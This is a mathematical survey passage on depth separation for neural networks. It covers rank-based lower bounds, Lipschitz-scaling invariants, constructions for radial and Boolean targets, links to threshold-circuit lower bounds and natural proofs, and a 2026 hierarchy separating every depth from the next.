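A depth-3 network of width of order d^(5/2)·(d + log(1/ε))/ε is enough for a root-mean-square error of ε. Gaussian inputs can be arbitrarily long, so the construction is accurate only within a radius that almost no input exceeds. Beyond that radius, its output stays between −1 and 1. Its weights are at most of order d + log(1/ε). Depth-2 networks under the same weight limit still need exponential width.

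The authors verified every theorem, lemma, proposition and corollary in the paper with Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks each logical step by computer. These include the lower bound for sums of ridge functions and the results on the depth-3 network, with its width and weight limits. The proofs use only Lean's standard axioms and leave no step unproved. Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Sol, two large language models, helped write the proofs. Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem, so the authors themselves audited the statements of the theorems, lemmas and corollaries.

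### Large neurons that cancel

Both proofs limit the size of each neuron, while Eldan and Shamir's lower bound allows unrestricted weights. The proofs need this limit because they add up the neurons' separate correlations with the target, and two enormous neurons can mostly cancel, leaving a function of ordinary size.

An example with arrows in a plane in place of functions shows how that could defeat the argument. Let the target be (1, 0) and the two neurons be (1/2, 500) and (1/2, −500). Each neuron has a correlation of only 0.001 with the target, yet their sum is exactly the target. The inequality doesn't rule this out, because with A = 1, 1/√N = 0.001 and neurons whose sizes add up to 1,000, it implies only that the error is at least 1 − 2 = −1.

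ReLU neurons can cancel like this too. The function [ReLU(t + η) − ReLU(t)]/η rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of length η and is constant on either side. If η is one millionth, each term is on the order of a million on typical inputs, but their difference stays between 0 and 1.

For ReLU networks, this kind of cancellation requires a steep function. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) considers depth-2 ReLU networks on a ball, rewritten so that every weight vector has length 1 and no two neurons bend along the same hyperplane. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, no output weight exceeds 2L, because bends along different hyperplanes cannot cancel. With a smooth activation, even a function with a small Lipschitz constant can require large weights. For example, when two neurons approximate x², their output weights grow without limit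 as the error shrinks.

Shmalo's lemma does not remove the weight limit from the two separations. A network's L2 error barely constrains its steepest slope, since the network may be very steep on a tiny fraction of the inputs.

### A proof without a weight limit

*Harmonic analysis on the sphere and depth separation for neural networks* (de la Salle, 2019) proves the lower bound for Daniely's target without any limit on the weights, using the rank of a matrix instead of correlations.

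Choose N orthonormal harmonics Y₁, …, Y_N of degree n. The target's degree-n part is a multiple of

Y₁(x)·Y₁(x′) + … + Y_N(x)·Y_N(x′).

The coefficients of the products Yᵢ(x)·Yⱼ(x′) form the N × N identity matrix. For a single neuron, the coefficient of Yᵢ(x)·Yⱼ(x′) is a multiple of Yᵢ(v)·Yⱼ(v′), so the matrix is a column times a row and has rank at most 1. The matrix for a network with r neurons therefore has rank at most r.

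A matrix of rank r is a poor approximation to a large identity matrix. It sends every vector in some space of dimension at least N − r to zero, while the identity leaves those vectors unchanged. The squared differences between the entries of the two matrices therefore add up to at least N − r. Large weights and cancellation can change the entries, but they can't raise the rank above r. Adding up all degrees from n upwards gives

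E(G − F)² ≥ A²·(1 − r/N(d, n)).

In the example with d = 100, getting below half of A² now takes at least 1.7 × 10^238 neurons, whatever their weights. Daniely's inequality gave a lower bound of 2 × 10^56 neurons for weights up to 2^100. *Exponential Separations in Symmetric Neural Networks* (2022) uses a similar rank bound for a different architecture.

This result is relevant to whether an exponential separation of depth 3 from depth 2 can hold with unrestricted weights when the inputs stay within a polynomial distance of the origin, which Safran still listed as an open question in 2026.

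De la Salle's bound shows that it can. The inputs lie on two spheres of radius 1, and stretching them by a factor of order d³ reduces the target's Lipschitz constant to order 1. Safran's distribution also has a density, which a distribution on two spheres lacks. Drawing the lengths of x and x′ independently and uniformly from [1, 2] provides one, and the rank bound still holds on average because it applies at each pair of lengths. De la Salle marked the note "not for publication", which may explain why the question stayed on the list. The question remains open for the deeper networks in Safran's theorem.

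The rank bound also removes the weight limit from the Gaussian separation. Let x and x′ be independent standard Gaussian vectors and put z = (x + x′)/√2, which is also standard Gaussian. Then

‖z‖² = (‖x‖² + ‖x′‖²)/2 + ⟨x, x′⟩.

When the lengths of x and x′ are fixed, their directions are uniform on the unit sphere, and the radial sine of z depends only on the inner product of these directions. A depth-2 network that takes z as input can then be rewritten as a depth-2 network of the same width that takes the two directions as input. For typical lengths, the sine completes about 4d cycles over the usual range of the inner product, so polynomials of degree below d cannot approximate it well. Since N(d, d) grows roughly like 4^d, depth-2 networks need width exponential in d to approximate this target, even with unrestricted weights.

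### Frequency, sign changes and degree

A high-frequency function can still be close to a low-degree polynomial, because the degree needed also depends on how far the inputs spread. An example is sin(√d·t), where t is the inner product of two inputs, one from each sphere. Its frequency grows with d, but t is usually of order 1/√d, so the argument of the sine stays of order 1. When d is large, a cubic polynomial captures about 99% of the function's variance.

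A polynomial of degree n in one variable changes sign at most n times. So if a function changes sign many more times than that, and its oscillations are large and cover a fixed share of the inputs, no polynomial of degree n can approximate it well. Counting sign changes is therefore a convenient way to prove that A² is large, but a function can have a large high-degree part without changing sign at all. Adding 2 to Daniely's sine makes it positive everywhere and leaves every part of degree 1 or more unchanged. A step function changes sign only once, yet it has parts of every odd degree. With a Gaussian input, the total mean square of the parts above degree n falls only like 1/√n.

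A function can be large by all three measures and still be easy for depth 2. With Gaussian inputs, one example is cos(2000πx₁), a fast wave in a single direction. The hard targets also spread their high-degree parts over exponentially many harmonics. For functions on a single sphere, Venturi and colleagues prove that depth-2 networks with width polynomial in d and 1/ε can approximate any function whose expansion in harmonics is sparse in a suitable sense. They also prove that polynomial width is insufficient when enough of the expansion is spread out at high degrees.

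Degree is also directly related to slope. Under Gaussian inputs, the average squared length of a function's gradient is the sum, over all degrees n, of n times the average square of its degree-n part. A target whose parts of degree d and above have total average square A² must therefore have a root-mean-square slope of at least A√d. Conversely, *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (2021) notes that low-degree Hermite polynomials can approximate any function with a bounded Lipschitz constant under Gaussian inputs.

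## How fast the target must vary

All the targets so far that require exponential width from depth-2 networks at constant accuracy get steeper as the number of inputs d grows. The exponential width could therefore come from the dimension itself or from the growing steepness. Separating the two causes requires a measure of steepness that does not depend on the units of the input and output.

### Trading slope, radius and accuracy

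Suppose a target f has Lipschitz constant L on inputs of length at most R, and every depth-2 network of a certain width approximates f with a root-mean-square error of at least ε. We can turn f into an equally hard target with Lipschitz constant 1 in two ways.

One way to make the target f vary more slowly is to divide its output by L. If a network N approximates f/L with error below ε/L, then L·N approximates f with error below ε, and it has the same width as N because only the output weights change. So approximating f/L to the stricter accuracy ε/L is as hard as approximating f to accuracy ε.

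The other option is to stretch the inputs by a factor of L and use the target f(x/L). If a network N approximated this function to within less than ε, then N(Lx) would approximate f equally well on the original inputs, and it differs from N only in its first-layer weights. So f(x/L) is still hard to approximate to accuracy ε, but over a domain of radius LR.

Safran and colleagues stated this rule in 2019. It means a lower bound for a steep target at constant accuracy also holds for a gentle target at high accuracy or on a large domain. If the theorem limits the weights, rescaling changes the limit by a power of L, which matters little when the limit is exponential in d and L is polynomial in d.

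Safran combines these quantities into one number, RL/I, where I is the difference between the target's largest and smallest values. Stretching the inputs by a factor a multiplies R by a and divides L by a, and multiplying the output by b multiplies both L and I by |b|, so neither changes RL/I. Safran uses this number for exact computation. For approximation, one must also express the error as a fraction of I.

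The invariant RL/I limits how often a function can oscillate. A function with Lipschitz constant L and a range of width I needs a distance of at least I/L to cross that range, so it can cross it at most RL/I times along a segment of length R. The invariant is at least 1/2 because the function can change by at most 2RL across a ball of radius R.

The triangle wave mⁿ has R = 1, L = 2ⁿ and I = 1, so its invariant is 2ⁿ, the number of times it crosses its range. For sin(2πd³‖x‖²) on the unit ball, the slope at distance r from the origin is at most 4πd³r and reaches this bound at r = 1, so L = 4πd³. Since I = 2, the invariant is 2πd³, or about 6.3 million when d = 100. Eldan and Shamir's target has slopes of up to order d² in a region of radius of order √d, so its invariant is of order d^(5/2) even without the heavy tails of the inputs. In Safran's 2026 hierarchy, the invariant is exponential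 in d because the inputs' distance from the origin is exponential in d.

In 2019 Safran and colleagues therefore asked whether depth 3 can still have an exponential advantage over depth 2 when the radius, Lipschitz constant and accuracy all stay fixed as d grows.

### Radial functions on the unit ball

Radial functions were the obvious candidates, but Safran and colleagues proved that they cannot provide such a gap. For every radial function with Lipschitz constant 1 on the unit ball, some depth-2 network of width

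exp(O(ε⁻⁹ log(d/ε)))

stays within ε of it at every point of the ball. This width is d/ε raised to a power of order ε⁻⁹, so it is polynomial in d for any fixed ε.

The theorem bounds the sup-norm error, so it covers every input distribution on the ball. For the uniform distribution alone, the result would be nearly trivial, because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface. The average of (1 − ‖x‖)² is only 2/((d + 1)(d + 2)), so a constant equal to the target's value on the surface has a root-mean-square error of at most about 1.4/d.

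The width is polynomial in d but enormous, because the bound's exponent is of order ε⁻⁹. A radial function with Lipschitz constant 1 has a range of at most 1 on the unit ball, so some constant is within 1/2 of it. The exponent is nevertheless of order 512 at ε = 1/2, and it is of order a billion at ε = 0.1. Safran and colleagues think a smaller power than ε⁻⁹ may be possible, but their method would still give a width at least exponential in 1/ε.

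### From random neurons to powers of the length

The construction begins with neurons whose activation is the exponential function. Choose a unit vector w at random, with all directions equally likely, and consider exp(⟨w, x⟩). Its average over w depends only on the length of x:

F_d(‖x‖) = 1 + ‖x‖²/(2d) + ‖x‖⁴/(8d(d + 2)) + …

The odd powers cancel because w and −w are equally likely. For some choice of directions, the average of ⌈36/ε²⌉ such neurons stays within ε of F_d on the whole ball, and the number of neurons does not depend on d. Replacing each exponential with on the order of 1/ε ReLUs gives an ordinary depth-2 network with on the order of 1/ε³ neurons.

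The next step extracts single powers of ‖x‖ from F_d. For a small number η,

2d·(F_d(η‖x‖) − 1)/η² = ‖x‖² + η²‖x‖⁴/(4(d + 2)) + …,

and everything after ‖x‖² vanishes as η shrinks. To get ‖x‖⁴, one combines F_d(η‖x‖) and F_d(η²‖x‖) with weights that cancel the ‖x‖² terms. In general, k shrunken copies of F_d give ‖x‖^(2k).

These combinations multiply F_d by large numbers (2d/η² in the first case), which multiplies its approximation error by the same amount. The network must therefore approximate F_d very accurately, which raises the width needed for ‖x‖^(2k) to (d/ε)^(O(k²)). For fixed k, this is still polynomial in d and 1/ε, so a depth-2 network of polynomial width can approximate even ‖x‖⁴, which contains every product xᵢ²xⱼ².

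Finally, an even polynomial in ‖x‖ approximates the target. A degree n of order 1/ε³ is enough, with coefficients no larger than 2ⁿ. The highest power requires an exponent of order n². Because the coefficients can be so large, each power must be accurate to about 2⁻ⁿ, which adds another factor of n. The total exponent is of order n³, which gives the ε⁻⁹.

### Polynomial in d or in 1/ε, but not both

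When the dimension is fixed and the accuracy varies, a different construction is better. Safran and colleagues show that width exp(O(d log(1/ε))), a power of 1/ε with an exponent of order d, is also enough for radial functions with Lipschitz constant 1. They average the target at each point over random Gaussian shifts with root-mean-square length ε/2, which changes it by at most ε/2 and suppresses its high frequencies. They then obtain the network from a 2018 theorem of Klusowski and Barron, which extends Barron's bound to the sup norm.

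No construction can have a width polynomial in both d and 1/ε. To prove this, Safran and colleagues consider the function

sin(2πd³‖x‖²)/(2πd³),

whose Lipschitz constant is only 2. Suppose a depth-2 network approximates it to within a small constant times 1/d³. Multiplying the network's output by 2πd³ gives an approximation of the original sine to constant accuracy, and Daniely's bound says that this takes exponential width. But a width polynomial in d and 1/ε would be polynomial in d at this accuracy. The argument inherits Daniely's limit on the weights, although de la Salle's rank bound makes the limit unnecessary.

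Their other example does not oscillate at all. The function c(x) = max(0, 1 − ‖x‖) is a cone with its peak at the origin. The combination

(1 + r/δ)·c(x/(r + δ)) − (r/δ)·c(x/r)

equals 1 on the ball of radius r and falls to 0 over a further distance δ. Two cones therefore make a ball with a steep edge, and Eldan and Shamir's target is a signed sum of balls. If depth-2 networks could approximate the cone accurately enough, they could approximate that target too.

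The factor r/δ amplifies errors, so the conclusion holds only at high accuracy. For a suitable heavy-tailed distribution, depth-2 networks need exponential width to approximate the cone with a root-mean-square error of order d⁻⁶. With 100 inputs, d⁻⁶ is 10⁻¹². A function with a single gentle peak can therefore be hard for depth-2 networks to approximate, but this proof shows it only when the allowed error shrinks as d grows.

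### Lipschitz functions on a cube

In *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (2021), Hsu, Sanford, Servedio and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis drop the assumption of radial symmetry. They consider every function with Lipschitz constant L on the cube [−1, 1]^d, with uniformly distributed inputs and a root-mean-square error of ε. Their depth-2 networks have random first-layer weights, chosen without reference to the particular target, so only the output weights can adapt to it. The width that these networks need for the whole class is

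exp(Θ(min{(L²/ε²)·log(dε²/L² + 2), d·log(L²/(ε²d) + 2)})),

where Θ means that the upper and lower bounds match up to constant factors in the exponent. The width is polynomial in d when L/ε is fixed, and polynomial in L/ε when d is fixed, much as for radial functions.

The upper bound comes from Fourier analysis. Suppose first that the target has matching values on opposite faces of the cube. It is then a sum of waves with frequency vectors K, whose coordinates are whole numbers that count the cycles along each side. If α_K is the root-mean-square size of a wave, its slope has root-mean-square size π‖K‖α_K. The target's average squared slope is therefore the sum of π²‖K‖²α_K², which is at most L². Leaving out the waves with ‖K‖ ≥ k therefore adds at most L²/(π²k²) to the squared error.

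With 100 inputs, this gives:

| Waves kept | Number of waves | Root-mean-square error at most |
|---|---|---|
| Constant only | 1 | 0.32L |
| ‖K‖² ≤ 1 | 201 | 0.23L |
| ‖K‖² ≤ 2 | 20,001 | 0.18L |
| ‖K‖² ≤ 3 | 1,313,601 | 0.16L |
| ‖K‖² ≤ 4 | 64,053,401 | 0.14L |

The number of waves with ‖K‖² ≤ q grows like d^q, so it is polynomial in d for any fixed accuracy. Each wave is a ridge function, which a depth-2 network can approximate with neurons along K. If the target's values on opposite faces don't match, reflecting it into a larger cube makes them match and changes the required frequencies by only a constant factor. The error of the best constant approximation does not grow with d, even though the cube's corners are at distance √d from the centre.

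For the lower bound, the authors use the fact that the linear combinations of r fixed neurons span at most r dimensions. Given N orthogonal functions of average square 1, at least one has an expected squared distance of at least 1 − r/N from that span. Low-frequency sine waves provide a very large N. One explicit example is

4√2·ε·sin(π(x₁ + … + x_ℓ)),

where ℓ is the smaller of d/2, rounded up, and L²/(32π²ε²), rounded down. If the distribution of the random weights treats all coordinates alike, the network needs at least C(d, ℓ)/4 neurons to bring the error down to ε with probability above one half. With d = 100 and ℓ = 50, that is about 2.5 × 10²⁸ neurons.

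But this sine wave is a ridge function. For ℓ = 50, about 100 ReLUs in the direction of x₁ + … + x₅₀ can approximate it with a zigzag to within the same error. So the lower bound applies to networks whose first layer is chosen at random, which can need exponential width even when a small depth-2 network without that restriction is sufficient. The upper bound is the relevant result for depth separation, because it shows that under the uniform distribution on the cube, no target with a constant Lipschitz constant can require exponential width at depth 2 for constant accuracy.

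### A Boolean function inside a ball

These results left open the case of non-radial targets whose inputs are far from uniform. In 2024 Safran, Reichman and Valiant found such a target, with an exponential gap between depths 2 and 3 even though the radius, Lipschitz constant and accuracy are all constant.

The target is based on the inner product modulo 2 of two d-bit strings x and y. This inner product is 1 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd, and 0 if it is even. For x = 110 and y = 011, both strings have a 1 only in the middle position, so the value is 1.

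There are 2^(2d) possible pairs of strings. Shrinking them to fit inside a ball of constant radius would leave two pairs that differ in one bit only about 1/√d apart. Changing that bit can change the answer, so the target's Lipschitz constant would have to be of order √d.

To avoid this, Safran and colleagues give every pair of strings a tag, which is a point in 2d extra dimensions. A ball of constant radius in 2d dimensions has room for 2^(2d) tags that are at least a constant distance apart. The input has 4d coordinates, 2d for the tag and 2d for the shrunken bits. The input distribution is uniform over tiny cubes, one at each tagged pair. The target is constant on each cube, and the cubes are at least a constant distance apart, so the target's Lipschitz constant on these inputs is bounded independently of d. By Kirszbraun's theorem, the target extends to the whole ball with the same Lipschitz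 constant.

A depth-3 ReLU network of width 2d computes the target exactly on the tiny cubes, and it ignores the tags. Let a and b be matching coordinates of the two strings, rescaled so that a bit of 0 becomes a number between 0 and 1/4 and a bit of 1 becomes a number between 3/4 and 1. Then

ReLU(4a + 4b − 5) − ReLU(4a + 4b − 6)

is 1 if both bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Adding these up over all d positions gives the count, and the second hidden layer applies a zigzag that is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones.

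A depth-2 network has an L2 error above 1/400 unless its width is at least exp(Ω(d))/poly(C), where C is its largest weight in absolute value. This lower bound also holds for threshold neurons and for any activation with a bounded Lipschitz constant. Always predicting 1/2 gives an error of 1/4, so 1/400 is 1% of that baseline. Safran and colleagues say their proof can raise the 1/400 to just below 1/16, which would still allow a depth-2 network to remove three quarters of the baseline error.

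### From most inputs to every input

The proof assumes that a small depth-2 network has error below 1/400 and derives a contradiction. It first reduces the problem to one with binary inputs. At some fixed position within the tiny cubes, the network's error is about as low as its average error, and adjusting the first-layer biases can account for the shift to that position.

The proof then removes the tags. It matches tags to strings at random, so a network could exploit them only by memorising an exponentially long table, which it cannot do with limited width and weights. Fixing one suitable tag leaves a depth-2 network that approximates the inner product modulo 2 on uniformly random bits with an L2 error of at most 1/398.

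That network could still be badly wrong on some strings. To correct this, Safran and colleagues use a random self-reduction, a procedure that turns any input into a nearly random one with the same answer. Given x and y, it works as follows:

1. Choose random strings x′ and y′, and replace (x, y) with the four pairs (x + x′, y + y′), (x′, y′), (x + x′, y′) and (x′, y + y′), adding bit by bit modulo 2.
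2. Append 100d random pairs of bits, with an even number of pairs in which both bits are 1.
3. Shuffle all 104d positions, moving the two bits of each pair together.

None of these steps changes the answer. Expanding the four inner products from the first step gives the inner product of x and y once and every other term an even number of times. For example, with single bits x = y = 1, x′ = 1 and y′ = 0, the four products are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which add up to 1, the product of x and y.

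Even if x and y are all zeros, the randomised input is spread widely over the possible strings of length 104d. The square root of the sum of its squared probabilities is at most 8 times the value for the uniform distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if a network for strings of this length has an L2 error of 1/398, its average absolute error on the randomised inputs is at most 8/√398, or about 0.40.

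The next step is to average the network's outputs over many independent randomisations of the same input. If the number of randomisations is a large enough polynomial in d, C and the width, then for any given input the probability that the average is more than 0.45 from the right answer is less than 2^(−2d). Since there are only 2^(2d) inputs, some fixed set of random choices keeps the average within 0.45 of the right answer for all of them. The right answer is always 0 or 1, so rounding the average gives it exactly.

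This whole computation fits in a depth-2 network. Once the random choices are fixed, the procedure only copies, moves and flips bits and inserts constants. These operations are all affine (flipping a bit b gives 1 − b), so the first layer can absorb them. Averaging depth-2 networks gives another depth-2 network. Replacing its activations with thresholds and rounding the output gives a depth-2 threshold circuit for the inner product modulo 2. Such a circuit needs exponential size when its weights are bounded, so the original network must have been exponentially wide.

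### Why the positive results still hold

The 2024 theorem shows that the answer to the 2019 question is yes for networks with limited weights. The target's invariant stays constant as the dimension d grows, so the difficulty comes from the dimension rather than from increasing steepness.

The theorem on radial functions does not apply because the target's value depends on which bits are 1, not just on the input's length. The theorem for the cube does not apply either, because the tiny cubes fill only an exponentially small part of the space. An approximation could be wrong on all of them and still have a very small average error under the uniform distribution.

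Venturi and colleagues' positive result for inputs within a constant radius assumes a limit on the weights into each neuron of the depth-3 network, and the network for the inner product exceeds that limit. This network doesn't use the tags, so it must distinguish strings only about 1/√d apart, which requires first-layer weights of order √d.

The remaining restriction is the limit on the depth-2 network's weights. The proof needs this limit to show that the network cannot exploit the tags, to control the average over randomisations and to apply the circuit bound. Safran and colleagues consider the limit mild because a depth-2 network needs either exponential width or exponentially large weights, and stable gradient descent would take exponentially many steps to produce weights that large. In August 2026, Safran still listed it as an open question whether the same separation can hold with unrestricted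 weights and inputs within a constant radius.

De la Salle's rank bound does not settle this question, because a function with Lipschitz constant 1 has variance at most of order 1/d on the two unit spheres it uses. A target needs a Lipschitz constant of at least order √d to vary by a constant amount there, so a separation with a constant invariant requires a different input distribution.

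## Separating every depth from the next

Every exponential gap between fixed depths discussed so far has compared depth 3 with depth 2. Telgarsky's triangle wave gives gaps at greater depths, but only by letting the efficient network's depth grow. For ten years after Eldan and Shamir's theorem, nobody found an exponential gap between two fixed depths of 3 or more. The proofs for depth 2 do not extend to deeper networks, and a link to old problems about Boolean circuits suggested that new proofs would be very hard to find.

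### Why the depth-2 proofs stop at depth 2

The Fourier and harmonic arguments rely on a depth-2 network being a sum of ridge functions. A neuron in a second hidden layer applies its activation to a sum of many ridge functions, so its output can vary in every direction at once. For example, it can approximate the indicator of a ball, and its frequencies need not lie near a single line.

The earlier targets can't separate every constant depth from the next either. Vardi and Shamir proved that if the target and a reasonably well-behaved input distribution are both radial, no constant depth above 3 has an advantage over depth 3. If a network of constant depth and polynomial width approximates h(‖x‖), then along a typical ray from the origin it is a piecewise linear function with polynomially many pieces that closely approximates h. A depth-3 network can therefore approximate the target in the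 usual way, by first approximating ‖x‖². For a target that depends on one coordinate, even depth 2 is enough, by the earlier count of linear pieces.

### Threshold circuits

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem for Boolean circuits since the 1980s. A threshold circuit is a network with 0/1 inputs in which every unit, including the output unit, is a gate that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and 0 otherwise.

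The standard hard function for depth 2 is the inner product modulo 2 of two d-bit strings x and y, which also underlies the 2024 separation inside a ball. A depth-3 circuit of width d computes it. The first layer tests whether x and y are both 1 at each position. The second layer has d gates, which test whether the number of such positions is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to d. Adding the outputs of these d gates with alternating signs gives 1 if the number is odd and 0 if it is even.

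In a 1987 paper, published in full in 1993, Hajnal, Maass, Pudlák, Szegedy and Turán proved that depth-2 circuits with small integer weights need exponentially many gates to compute this function. For the proof, let f be +1 where the inner product is 1 and −1 where it is 0, and choose x and y uniformly at random.

- **Rectangles.** A rectangle is a set of pairs (x, y) with x in some set S and y in some set T. The 2^d × 2^d matrix with entries f(x, y) has orthogonal rows, and this keeps the sum of f over any rectangle below 2^(3d/2) in absolute value. There are 2^(2d) pairs in total, so the correlation of f with the indicator of a rectangle is at most 2^(−d/2).
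- **One gate.** A first-layer gate compares ⟨a, x⟩ + ⟨b, y⟩ with a threshold. If its weights are integers of size at most C, then ⟨a, x⟩ takes at most dC + 1 values. Once that value is fixed, the gate accepts a rectangle, so its correlation with f is at most (dC + 1)·2^(−d/2).
- **The output gate.** The weighted sum at the output, minus a threshold halfway between two integers, has the same sign as f and is at least 1/2 in size. Its correlation with f is therefore at least 1/2. If there are r first-layer gates and the output weights are also at most C, then r must be at least about 2^(d/2)/(2C(dC + 1)).

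With d = 100 and all weights equal to −1, 0 or 1, this gives more than five trillion gates. In 2013, Martens, Chattopadhyay, Pitassi and Zemel adapted the result to depth-2 networks with real-valued monotone activations. According to Bortolotto and colleagues, the 2013 version limits how much each neuron can contribute and requires a fixed margin between the two classes.

With unrestricted weights, ⟨a, x⟩ can take 2^d different values, and the second step gives nothing useful. Nobody has proved an exponential lower bound for depth-2 threshold circuits with arbitrary weights. Kane and Williams showed in 2016 that a polynomial-time function of n bits needs about n^1.5 gates in such circuits. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) extends that bound to depth-3 networks of sigmoid neurons with polynomial weights, up to logarithmic factors. No one has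 yet separated depth 3 from any larger constant depth, even for threshold circuits with small weights.

### Natural proofs

There is also reason to think that familiar methods cannot work at depth 4 and above. Razborov and Rudich (1997) noticed that most circuit lower bounds rely on a property that no function with a small circuit has, that a noticeable fraction of all functions have, and that a computer can test for in time polynomial in the length of the function's truth table, the list of its 2^n values. They called such arguments natural proofs.

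The inner-product argument fits this description. Almost every random function also has a tiny correlation with every rectangle, and we can confirm this by computing the largest singular value of a matrix.

A natural proof would contradict the widely held assumption in cryptography that small circuits with a secret key can compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can tell apart from truly random ones. The property used in the proof would be such a test, because random functions often have it and functions with small circuits never do. Naor and Reingold, and separately Krause and Lucks, constructed candidate pseudorandom functions with polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth 4. If these candidates are secure, no natural proof can establish a superpolynomial lower bound for threshold circuits of depth 4 or more.

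### From networks to circuits

None of this has to matter for networks with real inputs. Eldan and Shamir's theorem allows arbitrary weights, although the corresponding circuit problem is open. Vardi and Shamir showed in 2020 that the circuit problems do matter once the shallower network has depth at least 4, provided that the target and inputs are well behaved. They assume that:

- a box of polynomial size contains all but a δ fraction of the inputs, for every inverse-polynomial δ;
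- when all coordinates but one are fixed, the density of the remaining coordinate is at most polynomial, except with small probability;
- the target's values are at most polynomial in size, apart from a part with negligible average square.

Gaussian inputs and uniform inputs on a ball satisfy the conditions on the distribution. Let k′ > k ≥ 4 be constants, and suppose that polynomial-width networks can approximate the target to every inverse-polynomial accuracy at depth k′ but not at depth k. Then some function has polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth 3k′ + 1 but none of depth k − 2.

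To turn the deep network into a circuit, the proof first clips the network's output to [−B, B] and rounds every input coordinate to a fine grid. Rounding is unlikely to change the output much, even though unrestricted weights can make the network arbitrarily steep. Along any line parallel to an axis, the network has only a polynomial number p of linear pieces. A piece steeper than γ is at most 2B/γ long, since the output would otherwise leave [−B, B]. The steep pieces on the line therefore total at most 2Bp/γ in length, and the limit on the density makes rounding unlikely to cross one.

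On the grid, weights with polynomially many binary digits reproduce the network's output closely enough, so the whole computation becomes binary arithmetic. Threshold circuits can multiply two numbers at depth 3 and add polynomially many numbers at depth 2. In total, a circuit of depth 3k′ + 1 computes the digits of the output.

Suppose a polynomial-size circuit of depth k − 2 could compute the same digits. One hidden layer of ReLUs can convert almost every input to binary. Another k − 2 hidden layers can simulate the circuit, because ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is 1 for every integer z ≥ 0 and 0 for every negative integer. The output layer turns the digits back into a number. This network has k − 1 hidden layers, so its depth is k, and it approximates the target, which contradicts the assumption that no such network can.

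| Depth k of the shallower network | Circuits that a well-behaved separation would have to beat | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | none beyond single gates | no circuit barrier |
| 4 | depth 2 with arbitrary weights | open problem |
| 5 | depth 3 | open problem |
| 6 or more | depth k − 2, which is at least 4 | open problem, and no natural proof can solve it if the candidates are secure |

This obstacle doesn't apply to depth 3, because the same reasoning would yield only a function that a single threshold gate can't compute, and the parity of two bits is already known to be such a function.

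### A hierarchy for every depth

In August 2026 Safran proved the missing hierarchy by giving up the first of Vardi and Shamir's assumptions. For every k ≥ 2 and d ≥ 2, there are a target with values in [0, 1] and Lipschitz constant at most 1, and an input distribution with a density, such that:

- a depth-(k + 1) ReLU network of width at most Cd⁴ computes the target exactly, where C is a universal constant;
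- every depth-k ReLU network of width at most 2^d/(2d(k − 1)) has an L2 error of at least 1/24, whatever its weights.

The proof of the lower bound removes hidden layers one at a time until none are left. It does not rely on Fourier analysis or on how well polynomials approximate the target.

The construction starts with the tent h₀(x) = max(0, 1 − |x₁|) and inputs uniform on the cube (−1, 1)^d. A network without hidden layers is an affine function, and the calculation for one tooth of the triangle wave shows that no affine function has an error below 1/12. Safran then places a tiny copy of this problem near each of the 2^d points whose coordinates are all 1/2 or −1/2. Each later target contains a tiny copy of the whole previous arrangement near each of these points.

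The new target is hard only if each first-layer neuron bends within very few copies. A ReLU neuron bends only along a hyperplane and is affine on either side. If the copies sat exactly at the corners, the hyperplane x₁ = 1/2 would pass through half of them, and a few neurons could bend within them all. Safran therefore moves the corners slightly into general position, so that no hyperplane contains more than d of them.

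### Moving the corners cheaply

Random displacements would achieve general position, but the deep network has to undo them, and with only polynomially many neurons it cannot store a table of 2^d displacements. Safran instead computes the displacements from parities.

For a set A of coordinates, the parity of the number of negative coordinates in A is a zigzag applied to a sum, and 2d ReLUs can compute it. The zigzag is flat around each whole number, so its output is constant near each corner. About d³ randomly chosen sets give each corner a string of signs, one for each set, and the strings of any two corners agree in close to half of their places. This makes the strings nearly orthogonal, so any d + 1 of them are linearly independent.

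A single matrix B turns each string into a displacement of at most 1/(64d) per coordinate. B must keep every group of d + 1 displaced corners from lying on a common hyperplane. A group lies on one exactly when a certain determinant is zero. The product of all these determinants is a nonzero polynomial in the entries of B, with degree below 2^(d(d+2)). A nonzero polynomial cannot vanish everywhere on a grid with more values per entry than its degree, so a fine enough grid contains a matrix for which none of the determinants is zero.

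The proof's exponential scale comes from this grid. The entries of B have about d² binary digits, so a nonzero determinant may be as small as 2^(−O(d³)). The copies must be about that small so that no hyperplane can meet more than d of the cubes that contain them.

### Removing one layer at a time

Let s be a corner, q_s its displaced position, and r half the side of each little cube. Write Δ(x) for the displacement computed from the parities and τ(x) for the map that clips each coordinate to 1/2 or −1/2 away from zero. The copying map is

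S(x) = (x − Δ(x) − τ(x))/r.

At a point x = q_s + r·u in the little cube around q_s, subtracting Δ(x) gives s + r·u, subtracting τ(x) = s leaves r·u, and dividing by r gives u. So S maps every little cube onto the full cube [−1, 1]^d. The next targets are h₁(x) = h₀(S(x)) and then h₂(x) = h₁(S(x)), and each step adds one hidden layer of width O(d⁴). An input for the new target is drawn by choosing a corner at random and placing a shrunken input for the previous target there.

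Suppose a network of depth j + 1 and width w approximates h_j. Its first layer has at most w hyperplanes, which meet at most wd of the 2^d little cubes. On each of the other cubes, every first-layer neuron is either on or off throughout, so the first layer is an affine map there. This map merges into the next layer's weighted sums, leaving a network of depth j and width at most w that has to approximate h_(j−1) on that cube.

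Each removed layer thus costs a factor of 1 − wd/2^d. After k − 1 removals only an affine function and a tent are left, and the error of a depth-k network is at least

(1/12)·(1 − wd/2^d)^(k−1).

For widths up to 2^d/(2d(k − 1)), the second factor is at least 1/2, so the bound is at least 1/24. The bound holds for weights of any size, because larger weights do not let a hyperplane meet more cubes. Each tent is simple, but a narrow network fails because there are too many tents for it to bend at each one.

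### The numbers for 30 inputs

For d = 30 and k = 3, the theorem covers widths up to 2^30/120, or about 8.9 million neurons per layer. The inputs come from 2^60 tiny cubes, grouped into 2^30 clusters of 2^30 cubes each. In a depth-3 network of that width, the first hidden layer can touch at most a quarter of the clusters. In each untouched cluster, the second hidden layer can touch at most a quarter of the cubes. At least 9/16 of all the cubes therefore remain untouched, so the error is at least (9/16)/12, or about 0.047.

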